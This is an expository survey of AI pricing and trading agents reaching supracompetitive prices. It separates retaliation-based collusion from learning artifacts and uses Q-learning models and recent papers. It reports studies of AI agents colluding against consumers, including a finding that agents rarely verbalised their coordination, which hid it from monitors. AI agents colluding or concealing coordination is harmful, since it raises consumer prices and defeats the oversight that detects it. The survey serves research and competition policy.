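# Telling strategic coordination apart from shared learning artifacts in multi-agent AI

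## The question and the concepts it needs

Companies increasingly hand decisions to AI agents, programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, and several agents often act in the same setting. They can end up acting alike, or to their joint benefit, without being told to coordinate or agreeing to do so. Economists have studied this most closely in pricing, where learning programs in simulated markets often settle on prices well above the competitive level, for reasons that are still disputed.

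Suppose two pricing programs sell rival products and have both settled on a high price. Each may hold its price because the rival would retaliate against a cut by lowering its own price, and the later losses would exceed the gain from the cut. Alternatively, undercutting may be profitable, but neither program has tried it often enough to find out. Both explanations fit the same series of prices, and both have recent evidence behind them. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that in 36 percent of simulations the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of a simpler kind of program and concluded that high prices lasted there because "deviation is never tried".

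If the high price lasts because a price cut would bring retaliation, it is a case of *strategic coordination*, which is behaviour that depends on how others are expected to respond, where that response makes departing from the joint outcome unprofitable. The high price is instead a *learning artifact* if it lasts because the programs haven't tried cutting it. A learning artifact is a joint outcome that comes from the agents' training or from something they share, and not from their responses to each other. Neither term requires a mind, because a program expects retaliation only in the sense that its decision rule or stored estimates attach lower future profits to a price cut because of what the rival would do next.

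### The repeated pricing game

Most of the pricing research uses one model, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made standard for learning programs. In every period all sellers post a price at the same moment. Buyers divide themselves among the products, each seller collects its profit, and the game repeats without a known end. Sellers can see past prices, so today's price can depend on what a rival did yesterday. The quantity that seller $i$ sells is

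$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j} e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

and its profit is $(p_i-c)\,q_i$. Here $p$ is price, $a$ is product quality, $c$ is the cost of one unit, and $a_0$ sets how attractive it is to buy nothing. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the products are in buyers' eyes; when it is small, a slightly lower price draws almost everyone.

The model has two benchmark prices. The *competitive price* is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price for one period (the static Nash price). It can be above cost because products differ and each seller keeps some loyal buyers. The *monopoly price* maximises the sellers' combined profit. Any price above the competitive one is *supracompetitive*, whatever its cause. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put language models in charge of four sellers in this market, with unit cost 1, quality 2 and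 $\mu=0.25$. Each seller there earns 0.08 per period at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05.

Researchers place an outcome between these benchmarks with a *collusion index*, which is 0 at competition and 1 at joint monopoly. Some compute it on price and some on profit:

$$\frac{\bar p-p^N}{p^M-p^N}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where bars mark averages over sellers, $N$ the competitive benchmark and $M$ the monopoly one. The choice matters more than it might seem. If all four sellers in Lee's market charged 1.70, the price index would be about 0.51 and the profit index about 0.68. If all four charged 3.00, the price index would be about 2.3, while the profit index would be about −0.4, because so many buyers would leave. Someone who looked only at the profit index could mistake that market for a fiercely competitive one.

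### When retaliation can hold a price

Suppose all four sellers charge 2.05 and one considers cutting its price to 1.50. If its rivals stay at 2.05, the cut raises its profit for that period from 0.20 to 0.34 and lowers each rival's to 0.08. Suppose also that every rival follows grim trigger, the harshest simple rule, under which it charges the monopoly price until anyone undercuts and the competitive price forever after. Whether this deters the cut depends on the seller's patience, measured by the discount factor $\delta$, which is the value today of a profit of 1 next period.

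Holding the price is worth $0.20+0.20\delta+0.20\delta^2+\dots$, or $0.20/(1-\delta)$. Cutting earns 0.34 once and 0.08 in every later period. The threat deters the cut when

$$\frac{0.20}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;0.34+\frac{0.08\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and solving for $\delta$ gives

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{0.34-0.20}{0.34-0.08}\approx 0.54$$

The numerator is the immediate gain from the cut, and the denominator is how far profit falls afterwards. The largest immediate gain comes from cutting to about 1.60 rather than 1.50, which earns 0.355 and raises the threshold to 0.56. With two sellers the threshold is lower, about 0.40 in the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues. They set $\delta$ at 0.95. At that value, holding the price in Lee's market is worth 4.0, while cutting to 1.50 is worth 1.86.

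A threat also has to be credible, meaning that the punishers would want to carry it out. Grim trigger is credible because the competitive price is each seller's best reply when everyone else charges it. To check whether undercutting is profitable under grim trigger, it is enough to test a single cut, because once the rivals have reverted to the competitive price for good, the cutter can do no better than charge it too. That test is not enough when the punishment is short or mild, because a seller might lose by cutting once and returning to the old price, yet gain by cutting again during the punishment.

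When $\delta$ is above the threshold, retaliation *could* sustain the monopoly price, but sellers with $\delta=0.95$ may still be charging 2.05 for a different reason. If $\delta$ is close to zero, or if sellers cannot condition on past prices, retaliation cannot be keeping prices high.

### How a learning program can miss a better price

The programs in most of these simulations use *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs for each action in each situation. In the pricing game the situation, or state $s$, is usually the set of prices from the last period, and the action $a$ is the next price. With two sellers and 15 possible prices the table has 225 states and 3,375 cells. After each period the program changes one cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it chose:

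$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\left[\pi_t+\delta\max_{a}Q_t(s_{t+1},a)\right]$$

The new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and new evidence, which is the profit just earned, $\pi_t$, plus the discounted value of the best entry in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on the new evidence.

A program that always picked the price with the highest entry in its table would never test the others, so designers add random exploration. With probability $\varepsilon$ the program picks a price at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues reduced $\varepsilon$ over time, using $\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$. At the value of $\beta$ they examined most closely, $4\times10^{-6}$, $\varepsilon$ is about 67 percent after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million.

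A Q-learner can try a more profitable price and still rank it below its current one. Suppose a Q-learner with $\alpha=0.15$ and $\delta=0.95$ competes in Lee's market against three rivals that always charge 2.05. Its table entry for holding at 2.05 has settled at 4.0, since $0.20+0.95\times4.0=4.0$. Its entry for cutting to 1.50 is still at a starting value of, say, 2.0, and so are all its entries for the state that follows a cut. If it then tries the cut and earns 0.34, the new entry is $0.85\times2.0+0.15\times(0.34+0.95\times2.0)$, or about 2.04. The cut earned 0.34 instead of the usual 0.20, but its entry is still well below the one for holding. Cutting in every period would actually be worth 6.8. Enough further trials would correct the table, but they have to cover the state after the cut as well as the cut itself, and exploration declines over time.

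This is an *exploration failure*, in which agents keep an inferior action because they never tried the better one enough to learn its value. Learning alongside others makes it worse. When a program tried a price cut early on, its rivals were still pricing at random, so the profit it recorded was a poor guide to what the same cut would earn later. Language models have no such table, but something similar can happen to them. Lee showed the models only the last 20 rounds and their own short notes, not the demand formula, so a seller that had not lowered its price had no direct record of what lowering it would earn.

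### Rival explanations and what they predict

Agents may act alike for reasons other than retaliation and exploration failure. One is a *shared default*, an action that copies or relatives of one model choose because of common training or a common prompt, before seeing what others do. In Lee's experiment, every seller run by Google's Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 and every seller run by Anthropic's Claude opened at 2.50, before any of them had a rival's price to respond to. A common outside shock, such as a rise in the price of an ingredient, can also move every seller's price at once. It moves the competitive price too, so an analyst who keeps the old benchmark will wrongly conclude that prices are supracompetitive. Finally, agents that can exchange messages may agree on what to do.

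The explanations come apart when someone changes one thing and holds the rest still.

| Explanation | Change the partner | Change the incentive | Change an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to others | If the new partner never answers a cut, an agent that can notice this starts to undercut | Prices fall when patience drops below the threshold | Hiding rivals' past prices brings prices down; rewording the task matters little |
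| Exploration failure | A partner that never retaliates makes no difference until the agent explores again | High prices survive even when only current profit counts | More random trials, or profit figures for untried prices, bring prices down |
| Shared default | The agent's own choice stays the same; the match disappears if the new partner is a different model | Little effect, unless the new payoffs appear in the prompt | A new prompt moves all copies together |
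| Common outside shock | No effect | Patience has no effect | Removing the shock reverses the change, even for an agent acting alone |
| Agreement through messages | A partner that missed the messages does not follow | The agreement breaks if cheating pays and nothing enforces it | Closing the channel prevents new agreements; old ones may last |

If prices collapse when a seller is given a new partner, the collapse does not show whether retaliation had kept them high. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) studied bandit algorithms, which learn only from the profit on the price they chose and keep no record of rivals' prices to punish. Some of these algorithms kept prices high when all sellers ran the same version, but prices became competitive when sellers ran different algorithms. Prices can also collapse between sellers that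 do retaliate. Two sellers with trigger rules, one built around a price of 1.90 and the other around 2.05, would set off each other's punishments.

Incentives give a cleaner test. The 2023 note *Algorithmic collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, compared two ways of making Q-learners explore. Programs that explored at random priced competitively when patience ($\delta$) was low and charged high prices only when it was high, as expected if retaliation sustains those prices. Programs that began with inflated estimates, and explored only as disappointing results lowered them, reached high prices even with $\delta$ near zero. The test is imperfect because $\delta$ also appears in the update formula, so changing patience changes how the program learns. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that profits fell as they lowered $\delta$, then rose slightly at very low values, which they attributed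 to faster updating.

The obvious evidence of agreement is the agents' messages, but these can mislead in both directions. Agents may make promises they don't keep, or coordinate without writing anything about it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports an environment in which agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The people who own the programs may also have made the agreement instead. According to *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, Economic Policy's summary of work by the economist Joseph Harrington, if competing firms agree to adopt one vendor's pricing algorithm, the algorithm's prices should rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters should on average charge more than non-adopters.

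Several explanations can hold at once. A shared default may put all sellers at the same opening price, and their responses to each other may then keep them near it. Retaliation and exploration failure can also occur in the same pair of sellers. In the simulations of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a one-period price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs once the rival retaliated. Yet the best plan over many periods would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and the programs never found it. Whether such a pair is coordinating or stuck therefore depends on whether one is asking about the one-period cut or the longer plan.

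### What counts as collusion

Researchers use the term "algorithmic collusion" for at least three phenomena, according to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026): retaliation schemes, high prices among programs that have no memory and so cannot retaliate, and high prices among sellers that estimate demand as if they had no competitors. The third is a distinct kind of learning artifact, because more exploration does not necessarily correct a wrong model of the market.

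Most economists use the definition of collusion in Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019). Firms collude when they use "strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme", which rewards a firm for keeping to the high price and punishes it for departing. High prices alone are not collusion under this definition. In Harrington's example, an industry lobbies the government for a price floor and consumers pay more, but no firm keeps its price high because of what its rivals would do. In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues build on this definition by calling collusion *genuine* if a reward-punishment scheme holds prices up and *spurious* if prices stay high because agents miss a profitable price cut.

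Other definitions are based on the outcome. Bichler and colleagues adopt Abada and colleagues' definition of algorithmic collusion as any persistent supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. The rationale is that the price hurts consumers regardless of the policy or learning process that produced it. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) also defines collusion by its outcome, in which agents earn more than they would under competition and a third party ends up worse off. But it also treats Q-learners that reach such an outcome as having learned an implicit code of punishments. A 2023 note by Calvano and colleagues contains a counterexample, programs that charged high prices but had no memory and so could not punish anyone.

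One practical argument for insisting on the mechanism comes from Calvano and colleagues, who reasoned in 2020 that firms would quickly drop algorithms that grossly fail to optimise, so high prices resting on mistakes would hardly become an antitrust concern. This assumes that a firm can see the profit it is forgoing. In the story that opens Harrington's article, two managers adopt learning software, watch profits rise, and keep it. They could not tell from their accounts that an even better price existed. The outcome definition seems right for measuring harm, but predicting what would bring prices down requires knowing the mechanism.

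Lawyers usually also look for an agreement. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, notes that current legal theory centres on explicit agreements and treats other ways of reaching the same prices as lawful. American courts have spoken of "a meeting of minds". Harrington explains this focus by the difficulty of knowing a human manager's strategy, which outsiders have to infer from communication. A pricing program's strategy, by contrast, is written down and can be examined. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in *Management Science*, adds a separate requirement that the collusion be autonomous. It finds that Q-learning often does not produce "autonomous" collusion that would be a cartel risk in practice, in part because competitors in the simulations are committed to the same algorithm and learn to collude only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective.

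### What a learned policy can intend

If collusion requires intent, we need a definition of intent that can apply to a table of numbers or a neural network. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a functional definition that doesn't depend on consciousness. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting, which can be tested by asking whether the agent would still act the same way if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, since he would have lit the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed some other way.

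Their formal condition compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with some alternative $\hat\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\!\left[U_{\,Y=Y_\pi}\right]$$

The left side is the payoff the agent expects from choosing $\pi$, and the right side is the payoff it expects from the alternative if the outcomes $Y$ still turned out as they would have under $\pi$. When the inequality holds, and no smaller set of outcomes would make it hold, the agent's reason for choosing $\pi$ was to produce $Y$.

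Applied to Lee's market, the account separates the two explanations from the start of this section. Let $Y$ be the rivals' continued price of 2.05, and let the alternative be to cut to 1.50 in every period. For a seller with accurate estimates, holding its price is worth 4.0, and cutting with the rivals' prices guaranteed is worth 6.8. The inequality is satisfied, so the seller keeps its price up in order to keep its rivals' prices up. The Q-learner with the untested cut has 4.0 in its table for holding and about 2.04 for cutting. If the table stands in for its expectations, the inequality fails, and the Q-learner does not hold its price in order to keep its rivals' prices up. Neither seller intends to harm consumers in this sense. Both would set the same prices if the harm were guaranteed by other means, so the harm is a side effect, like Alice's car.

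Because an agent's expectations are hard to observe, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which experimenters fix the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the end of the level. When experimenters put the coin in front of the program, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. The behavioural version matches the one based on expectations only if the agent responds optimally to every such change and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better.

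That assumption is hard to apply to pricing agents. A *frozen policy*, a trained agent's decision rule with learning and exploration switched off, maps past prices to the next price. The experimenter may know that rivals will never retaliate, but the policy's input doesn't change, so it holds its price even if it learned to do so under threat. If learning is switched back on, a program that simply hadn't discovered the price cut may now find it, which would look like intent. Language models can at least read that their rivals' prices are guaranteed, but being told this may affect them in other ways. OpenAI's GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. Ward and colleagues offer two readings without choosing between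 them. GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions only once the user named the explosive, in which case the test is wrong and the teaching was unintentional. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the added words only shifted the balance from being helpful towards avoiding harm, in which case the test is right and the teaching may have been intentional.

Intent may also lie with the people who design the programs. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) treats the choice of learning parameters as a game that designers play before any program sets a price. It argues that pricing algorithms reach collusive prices only when designers have matched those parameters to each other, and that this matching is itself explicit collusion. On that view, why the programs set the prices they do hardly matters, and an investigator would look at who chose the parameters and what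 they knew about their competitors' choices.

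## Theory: how separate learners reach high prices without reciprocity

Two Q-learners can settle on cooperation in a game where defecting always pays more, even if they cannot remember past moves or punish defection. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, with cooperating standing for a high price and defecting for a low one. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Each learner keeps one estimate per action, takes the action with the higher estimate, and moves that estimate halfway towards the payoff it just received (a learning rate of 0.5, with no weight on the future). Both start with an estimate of 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating.

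In round 1 both defect and earn 1, so the estimate for defecting falls from 5 to 3. The estimate for cooperating is still 4, so both switch. They now earn 3 each round, and the estimate for cooperating falls to 3.5, 3.25, 3.125 and so on, approaching 3 without reaching it. It always stays above the estimate for defecting, so both cooperate indefinitely. Each learner has defected only against another defector, so neither has learned that defecting against a cooperator earns 4.

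Now suppose that one of them, A, tries defecting in round 5.

| Round | A | B | A's estimates afterwards (defect / cooperate) | B's estimates afterwards (defect / cooperate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 / 3.13 | 3 / 3.13 |
| 5 | defects (trial) | cooperates | 3.5 / 3.13 | 3 / 1.56 |
| 6 | defects | defects | 2.25 / 3.13 | 2 / 1.56 |
| 7 | cooperates | defects | 2.25 / 1.56 | 3 / 1.56 |
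| 8 | defects | defects | 1.63 / 1.56 | 2 / 1.56 |
| 9 | defects | defects | 1.31 / 1.56 | 1.5 / 1.56 |
| 10 | cooperates | cooperates | 1.31 / 2.28 | 1.5 / 2.28 |

The trial at first raises A's estimate for defecting to 3.5, correctly placing it above the estimate for cooperating. But B has just earned nothing by cooperating, so it switches to defecting too, and mutual defection brings A's estimate back down. By round 10 both are cooperating again, and both have lower estimates for defecting than they did before the trial.

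A's cooperation is a learning artifact. Rounds 6 to 9 look like a punishment, and the trial reduced A's earnings in rounds 5 to 9 from 15 to 7. But A doesn't cooperate in order to avoid that loss, because neither of its estimates accounts for how B would react to a defection.

It disappears if the learners also work out what the action they didn't take would have earned. After round 1, each would see that cooperating against a defector earns 0, and would lower its estimate for cooperating from 4 to 2. The estimate for defecting would still be higher, at 3, so both would keep defecting, with their estimates approaching 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating.

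### Updating one action or all of them

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) made this comparison in a simulated market. Two sellers, each with a unit cost of 2, offered identical goods, and the one with the lower price took all the buyers, who would pay up to 10. The pricing programs had no memory and were designed to consider only current profit, so retaliation was impossible. Under *asynchronous updating*, a program revised only its estimate for the price it had charged. Under *synchronous updating*, it also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's price, and revised all its estimates.

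With synchronous updating, all 100 simulated markets reached the competitive price of 2.13 within about 105 periods. With asynchronous updating, the median price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06.

The programs explored through *optimistic initialization* rather than random experiments. Asker and colleagues drew the starting estimates from between 10 and 20, although no seller could earn more than 8 in a period. Every price therefore earned less than estimated when a seller tried it, and the seller moved on to another. (The starting values in the prisoner's dilemma above work the same way.) The sellers tried every price this way, but mostly while the rival was also changing prices, and a price earned nothing whenever the rival's was lower. Estimates kept falling until the two sellers happened to charge the same price and half the market at that price was worth more than either seller's estimate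 for any other price. After that, both sellers stayed at that price and their other estimates no longer changed. In one run the sellers stopped at 8.89, where each earned about 3.4 per period, although undercutting by one step on the price grid would have earned about 6.8.

Prices like this can last because each seller's estimates are wrong only for prices it doesn't charge. Economists call this an *experience-based equilibrium*. It is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by changing its price.

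Such accidents were rarer with more sellers. All two-seller markets ended above the competitive price, compared with 71.5 percent of those with three sellers, 19.9 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten. Random experimentation helped less than one might expect. When Asker and colleagues added 10,000 periods of it, the median price was 8.03 at the lowest intensity and still 4.15 at the highest, where sellers chose at random 40 percent of the time even at the end. Building in a little economic knowledge worked much better. A program given only the rule that demand falls as price rises can infer that a lower price would have sold at least as much, and raise its estimates for lower prices accordingly.

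Synchronous updating does not fully prevent high prices when programs remember past prices and value future profit. A program can calculate what a price cut would have earned today, but not what would have followed, because the market never reaches the situation the cut would have created. In these simulations, synchronous updating gave prices well below those under asynchronous updating but still above the competitive level. Part of the excess came from something like a threat of lower future profits, but a comparison with programs that had no memory showed that much of it had other causes.

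None of this explains why the price gets stuck high rather than low. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that either can happen. They studied Q-learners that start with every estimate at zero and eventually stop experimenting. If all sellers charge the same profitable price throughout the experimental phase, the estimate for that price rises above zero while the others stay at zero, so the sellers keep charging it. The same argument applies to the competitive price. Missing information alone should therefore lead to a range of outcomes that depends on chance, and a consistent tendency towards high prices needs a further cause.

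### Spontaneous coupling

One possible explanation is the cycle that A and B went through in rounds 5 to 10. Banchio and Mantegazza showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that this cycle can repeat for as long as learning continues. They call it *spontaneous coupling*, meaning that the estimates of two independent learners move together because each learner's payoff depends on what both do.

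In their game, each player has two dollars and either keeps them (defects) or puts them into a pool (cooperates), which grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. If both cooperate, each gets $2g$, and if both defect, each keeps 2. If only one cooperates, the defector gets $2+g$ and the cooperator gets $g$. Defecting therefore pays $2-g$ more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The Q-learners had no memory and chose at random 10 percent of the time. They learned to defect when $g$ was low, but when it was high they mostly cooperated, with short and irregular bouts of defection.

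The cause is that the two estimates move at different speeds. A random choice between two actions lands on the preferred one half the time, so with exploration rate $\varepsilon$ a learner takes its preferred action with probability $1-\varepsilon/2$ and the other with probability $\varepsilon/2$. While both learners prefer cooperation, the estimates change on average in proportion to

$$\dot Q_C=\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\left[r_C+\gamma Q_C-Q_C\right],\qquad \dot Q_D=\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\left[r_D+\gamma Q_C-Q_D\right]$$

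where $r_C$ and $r_D$ are the average payoffs of the two actions against a partner who mostly cooperates, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. When both prefer defection, the weights change places.

During cooperation, occasional experiments with defection yield high payoffs, and $Q_D$ rises slowly. Once it passes $Q_C$ for one learner, that learner defects, the other soon follows, and payoffs drop. $Q_D$ then falls quickly, because both learners are defecting almost all the time. $Q_C$ barely changes and still reflects what cooperation was worth when the partner cooperated too, so when $Q_D$ drops below $Q_C$, both learners go back to cooperating.

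In the continuous-time version of the model, the estimates move towards the line $Q_C=Q_D$ from both sides, then slide along it to a resting point. With $g=1.8$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, both estimates are about 35.1 at that point, close to the 36 that permanent cooperation is worth and far above the 20 for permanent defection. Near the resting point, the gap between the estimates closes about 130 times as fast when $Q_D$ is higher as when $Q_C$ is higher, so the learners prefer cooperation about 99 percent of the time.

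This resting point exists only if exploration is below

$$\varepsilon(g)=1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

which is about 0.67 for $g=1.8$ and 0.095 for $g=1.1$. Where cooperation is attractive, learners would have to act at random two-thirds of the time to be sure of discovering that defection is better. Below the threshold, the starting estimates decide whether they end up cooperating. The proof assumes that both learners start with identical estimates. Without that assumption the system can behave chaotically, although the simulations still showed the same cycles.

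Banchio and Mantegazza also proved that the effect disappears when a learner revises its estimates for all actions at the same average speed. Synchronous updating achieves this, which explains the result of Asker and colleagues. Dividing each revision by the probability of the action taken also achieves it, because rarer actions then get larger revisions. This second method needs no information about rivals or demand.

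They argue that spontaneous coupling should count as collusion because it supports high prices systematically, not through a one-off mistake. Even so, we should not infer retaliation from the price record. They point out that coupled learners produce long stretches of high prices interrupted by brief price wars, and economists expect the same pattern from a cartel whose members cannot observe each other's behaviour perfectly.

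### Experiments in step

Spontaneous coupling arises even when learners experiment at independent, random times. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied a more direct link, which arises when the algorithms make no random choices. Their sellers used the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, which scores each price by its average profit plus a bonus that is larger for prices tried less often, then picks the price with the highest score. As Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) explain in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, two identical deterministic algorithms explore symmetrically, so neither ever observes what it would earn by undercutting the other.

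In Lee's market, a seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 alone earns more, but if all four sellers make the cut together, each one's profit falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Sellers that always experiment together would record only the fall and wrongly conclude that buyers care little about price. If the sellers used different algorithms or randomly timed their experiments, they would no longer change prices in step. This may partly explain why Bichler and colleagues found high prices among some identical algorithms and competitive prices among mixed ones.

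### Whether more exploration restores competition

Abada and Lambin (2023) attributed high prices to insufficient exploration. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, Abada and Lambin's programs kept too little information about the past to encode threats. The programs did not settle on high prices when they had full computational capacity, but could when their ability to explore was limited.

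Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, gave a formal version of the claim. They considered memoryless learners that never stop experimenting, and asked where the pair spends its time as the exploration rate shrinks towards zero. Outcomes that still take up a share of the time in this limit are called *stochastically stable*. Any price that both sellers charge can last if neither explores. When they explore occasionally, a pair at a high price can reach the competitive one through a series of single experiments, settling down after each. Leaving the competitive price takes at least two experiments close together. If a seller experiments once in a thousand periods, the wait for two experiments to coincide is around a million periods. The ratio of this wait to the wait for a single experiment grows without limit as exploration becomes rarer, so in the long run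 the pair is almost always at the competitive price. Xu and Zhao conclude that high prices in simulations come from insufficient learning.

One experiment may not be enough, as in the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, where A's trial ended in renewed cooperation. The theorem also seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza's result that *low* exploration sustains cooperation, but the two results use different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning steps become tiny while exploration stays fixed, so each change in the estimates averages over many experiments. Xu and Zhao keep the learning steps fixed and make experiments so rare that the learners settle completely between them. A real program is somewhere between these limits, and neither theorem establishes how long it would take to reach the predicted outcome.

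Xu and Zhao's simulations also weaken the patience test, which treats prices that fall with the discount factor as evidence of threatened retaliation. Their programs had no memory and so could not threaten to retaliate, yet patience still raised prices. On a scale from 0.1 (the competitive price) to 1, average prices were above 0.69 for most learning rates when the discount factor was 0.95, but never exceeded 0.20 when it was zero.

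They attribute this to the discounted future value in the Q-learning update, which inflates the estimates for all prices early in learning. The sellers then undercut each other step by step until even the winner earns less than its inflated estimate, and both jump back to higher prices. This cycle repeats until exploration has nearly ended, when both happen to choose the same high price and stay there.

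Firms may have a strategic reason to keep programs that miss profitable price cuts, even though the programs themselves aren't responding to any threat. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) models two owners who each choose an exploration rate for a memoryless Q-learner and then collect its long-run average payoff. In every equilibrium both owners earn strictly more than they would under competition. A program that explores more than its rival finds out sooner that defecting is profitable, and exploits the rival while it is still cooperating. Owners therefore choose more exploration than would be best for them jointly, but not enough to eliminate the high payoffs. A Q-learner limits how far others can exploit it, because it soon stops cooperating when cooperation earns nothing, as B did in round 6. An owner who understands this may therefore choose to leave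 a poorly exploring program alone.

### Trading agents: triggers and biased learning

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both retaliation and a learning artifact in the same simulated market, depending on how much noise other traders' random orders added. Their Q-learners knew an asset's true value and profited from the gap between that value and the price. Large orders narrow the gap for everyone, so trading cautiously corresponds to charging a high price. Each Q-learner could see the previous period's price.

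When noise was low, the programs learned *price-trigger strategies*. They traded cautiously as long as the last price was close to normal, and aggressively after it had moved too far. At one low noise level they reached about 0.75 on the profit-based collusion index, although their profits were only about 10 percent above the competitive level. When noise was high, the programs could infer little from the price about what the other trader had done, and they learned no trigger. They still earned more than they would under competition. Dou and colleagues call the first case "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

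They trace the second case to *over-pruning bias*, a tendency to discard aggressive orders after bad luck. Suppose an aggressive order earns 10 on average and a cautious one 9, and the learning rate is 0.1. If noise makes the aggressive order lose 20, its estimate falls from 10 to 7. The program then switches to the cautious order and doesn't correct the estimate until it tries the aggressive order again in a random experiment. If the aggressive order instead gains 40 by luck, its estimate rises to 13, the program keeps using it, and later results bring the estimate back towards 10. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and aggressive orders are more exposed to both.

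This differs from an ordinary exploration failure. In the baseline simulations, random exploration alone led a program to try each order more than a million times on average, but its estimates retained little of most results. With their learning rate of 0.01, the latest 100 updates of an estimate carry about 63 percent of the weight. Prolonging exploration made little difference to profits in the noisy market, while learning rates very close to zero largely removed the excess.

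Several other changes had different effects in the two cases:

| Change | Price-trigger strategies (little noise) | Over-pruning bias (much noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Force one trader to trade aggressively for one period | Both trade aggressively in the next period, and both lose | The trader returns to its old order; the other does not react |
| Move the price with an outside shock | No reaction to a small shock; reactions of similar size to all larger ones | No reaction |
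| Add noise | Collusion index falls | Collusion index rises |
| Make traders more patient | Collusion index rises | Little effect |
| Add traders | Collusion index falls from four traders upwards | Collusion index rises |
| Raise the learning rate | Profits are highest when it suits the pace at which exploration declines | Collusion index rises |

Dou and colleagues found stronger evidence than any of these when they removed the previous price from what the programs could see in the market with little noise, and the collusion index fell to zero. The effect of patience is weaker evidence, because Xu and Zhao found a similar effect without memory. The shares of simulations that Dou and colleagues assign to each mechanism are not independent evidence, because they sorted the simulations by how the traders responded to shocks.

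Their account of how the triggers develop also blurs the line between the two mechanisms. Early on, while the others trade at random, each program learns to favour aggressive orders. Once exploration fades, they settle into mutual aggression, which earns them little. Trading aggressively after a normal price now leads to this low-profit state, so its estimated value falls. The estimate for trading cautiously after a normal price hardly changes, because the programs rarely do it, and eventually it is the higher of the two. A stale estimate thus starts the cooperation, much as in spontaneous coupling, but the finished strategy punishes departures, so a high price can arise through one mechanism and be sustained by another.

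### High prices with neither threats nor mistakes

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that, unlike in the cases so far, prices can be high without a threat and without any seller failing to find a better action. In their model, one seller commits to a *no-regret* algorithm, which over time earns at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned in hindsight. A second seller then chooses its own pricing policy. It can draw its prices from a fixed distribution regardless of what its rival does, so it has no way to threaten the rival.

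A simplified case shows how this can work. Let costs be zero, let the monopoly price be 1, and let the cheaper seller win the single buyer. The follower draws its price so that the chance of its being at least $p$ is $1/(ep)$ for every $p$ between $1/e$ and 1, where $e\approx2.72$. It charges exactly 1 with probability $1/e$, or about 37 percent. If the learner charges any price $p$ in this range below 1, it expects to earn

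$$p\times\frac{1}{ep}=\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.37$$

All these prices earn the learner the same amount, and a slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the best. The learner then sells whenever the follower charges 1, and earns about 0.37 on average. The follower sells the rest of the time, at lower prices, and earns about the same. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, whereas competition would have driven the price to nearly zero.

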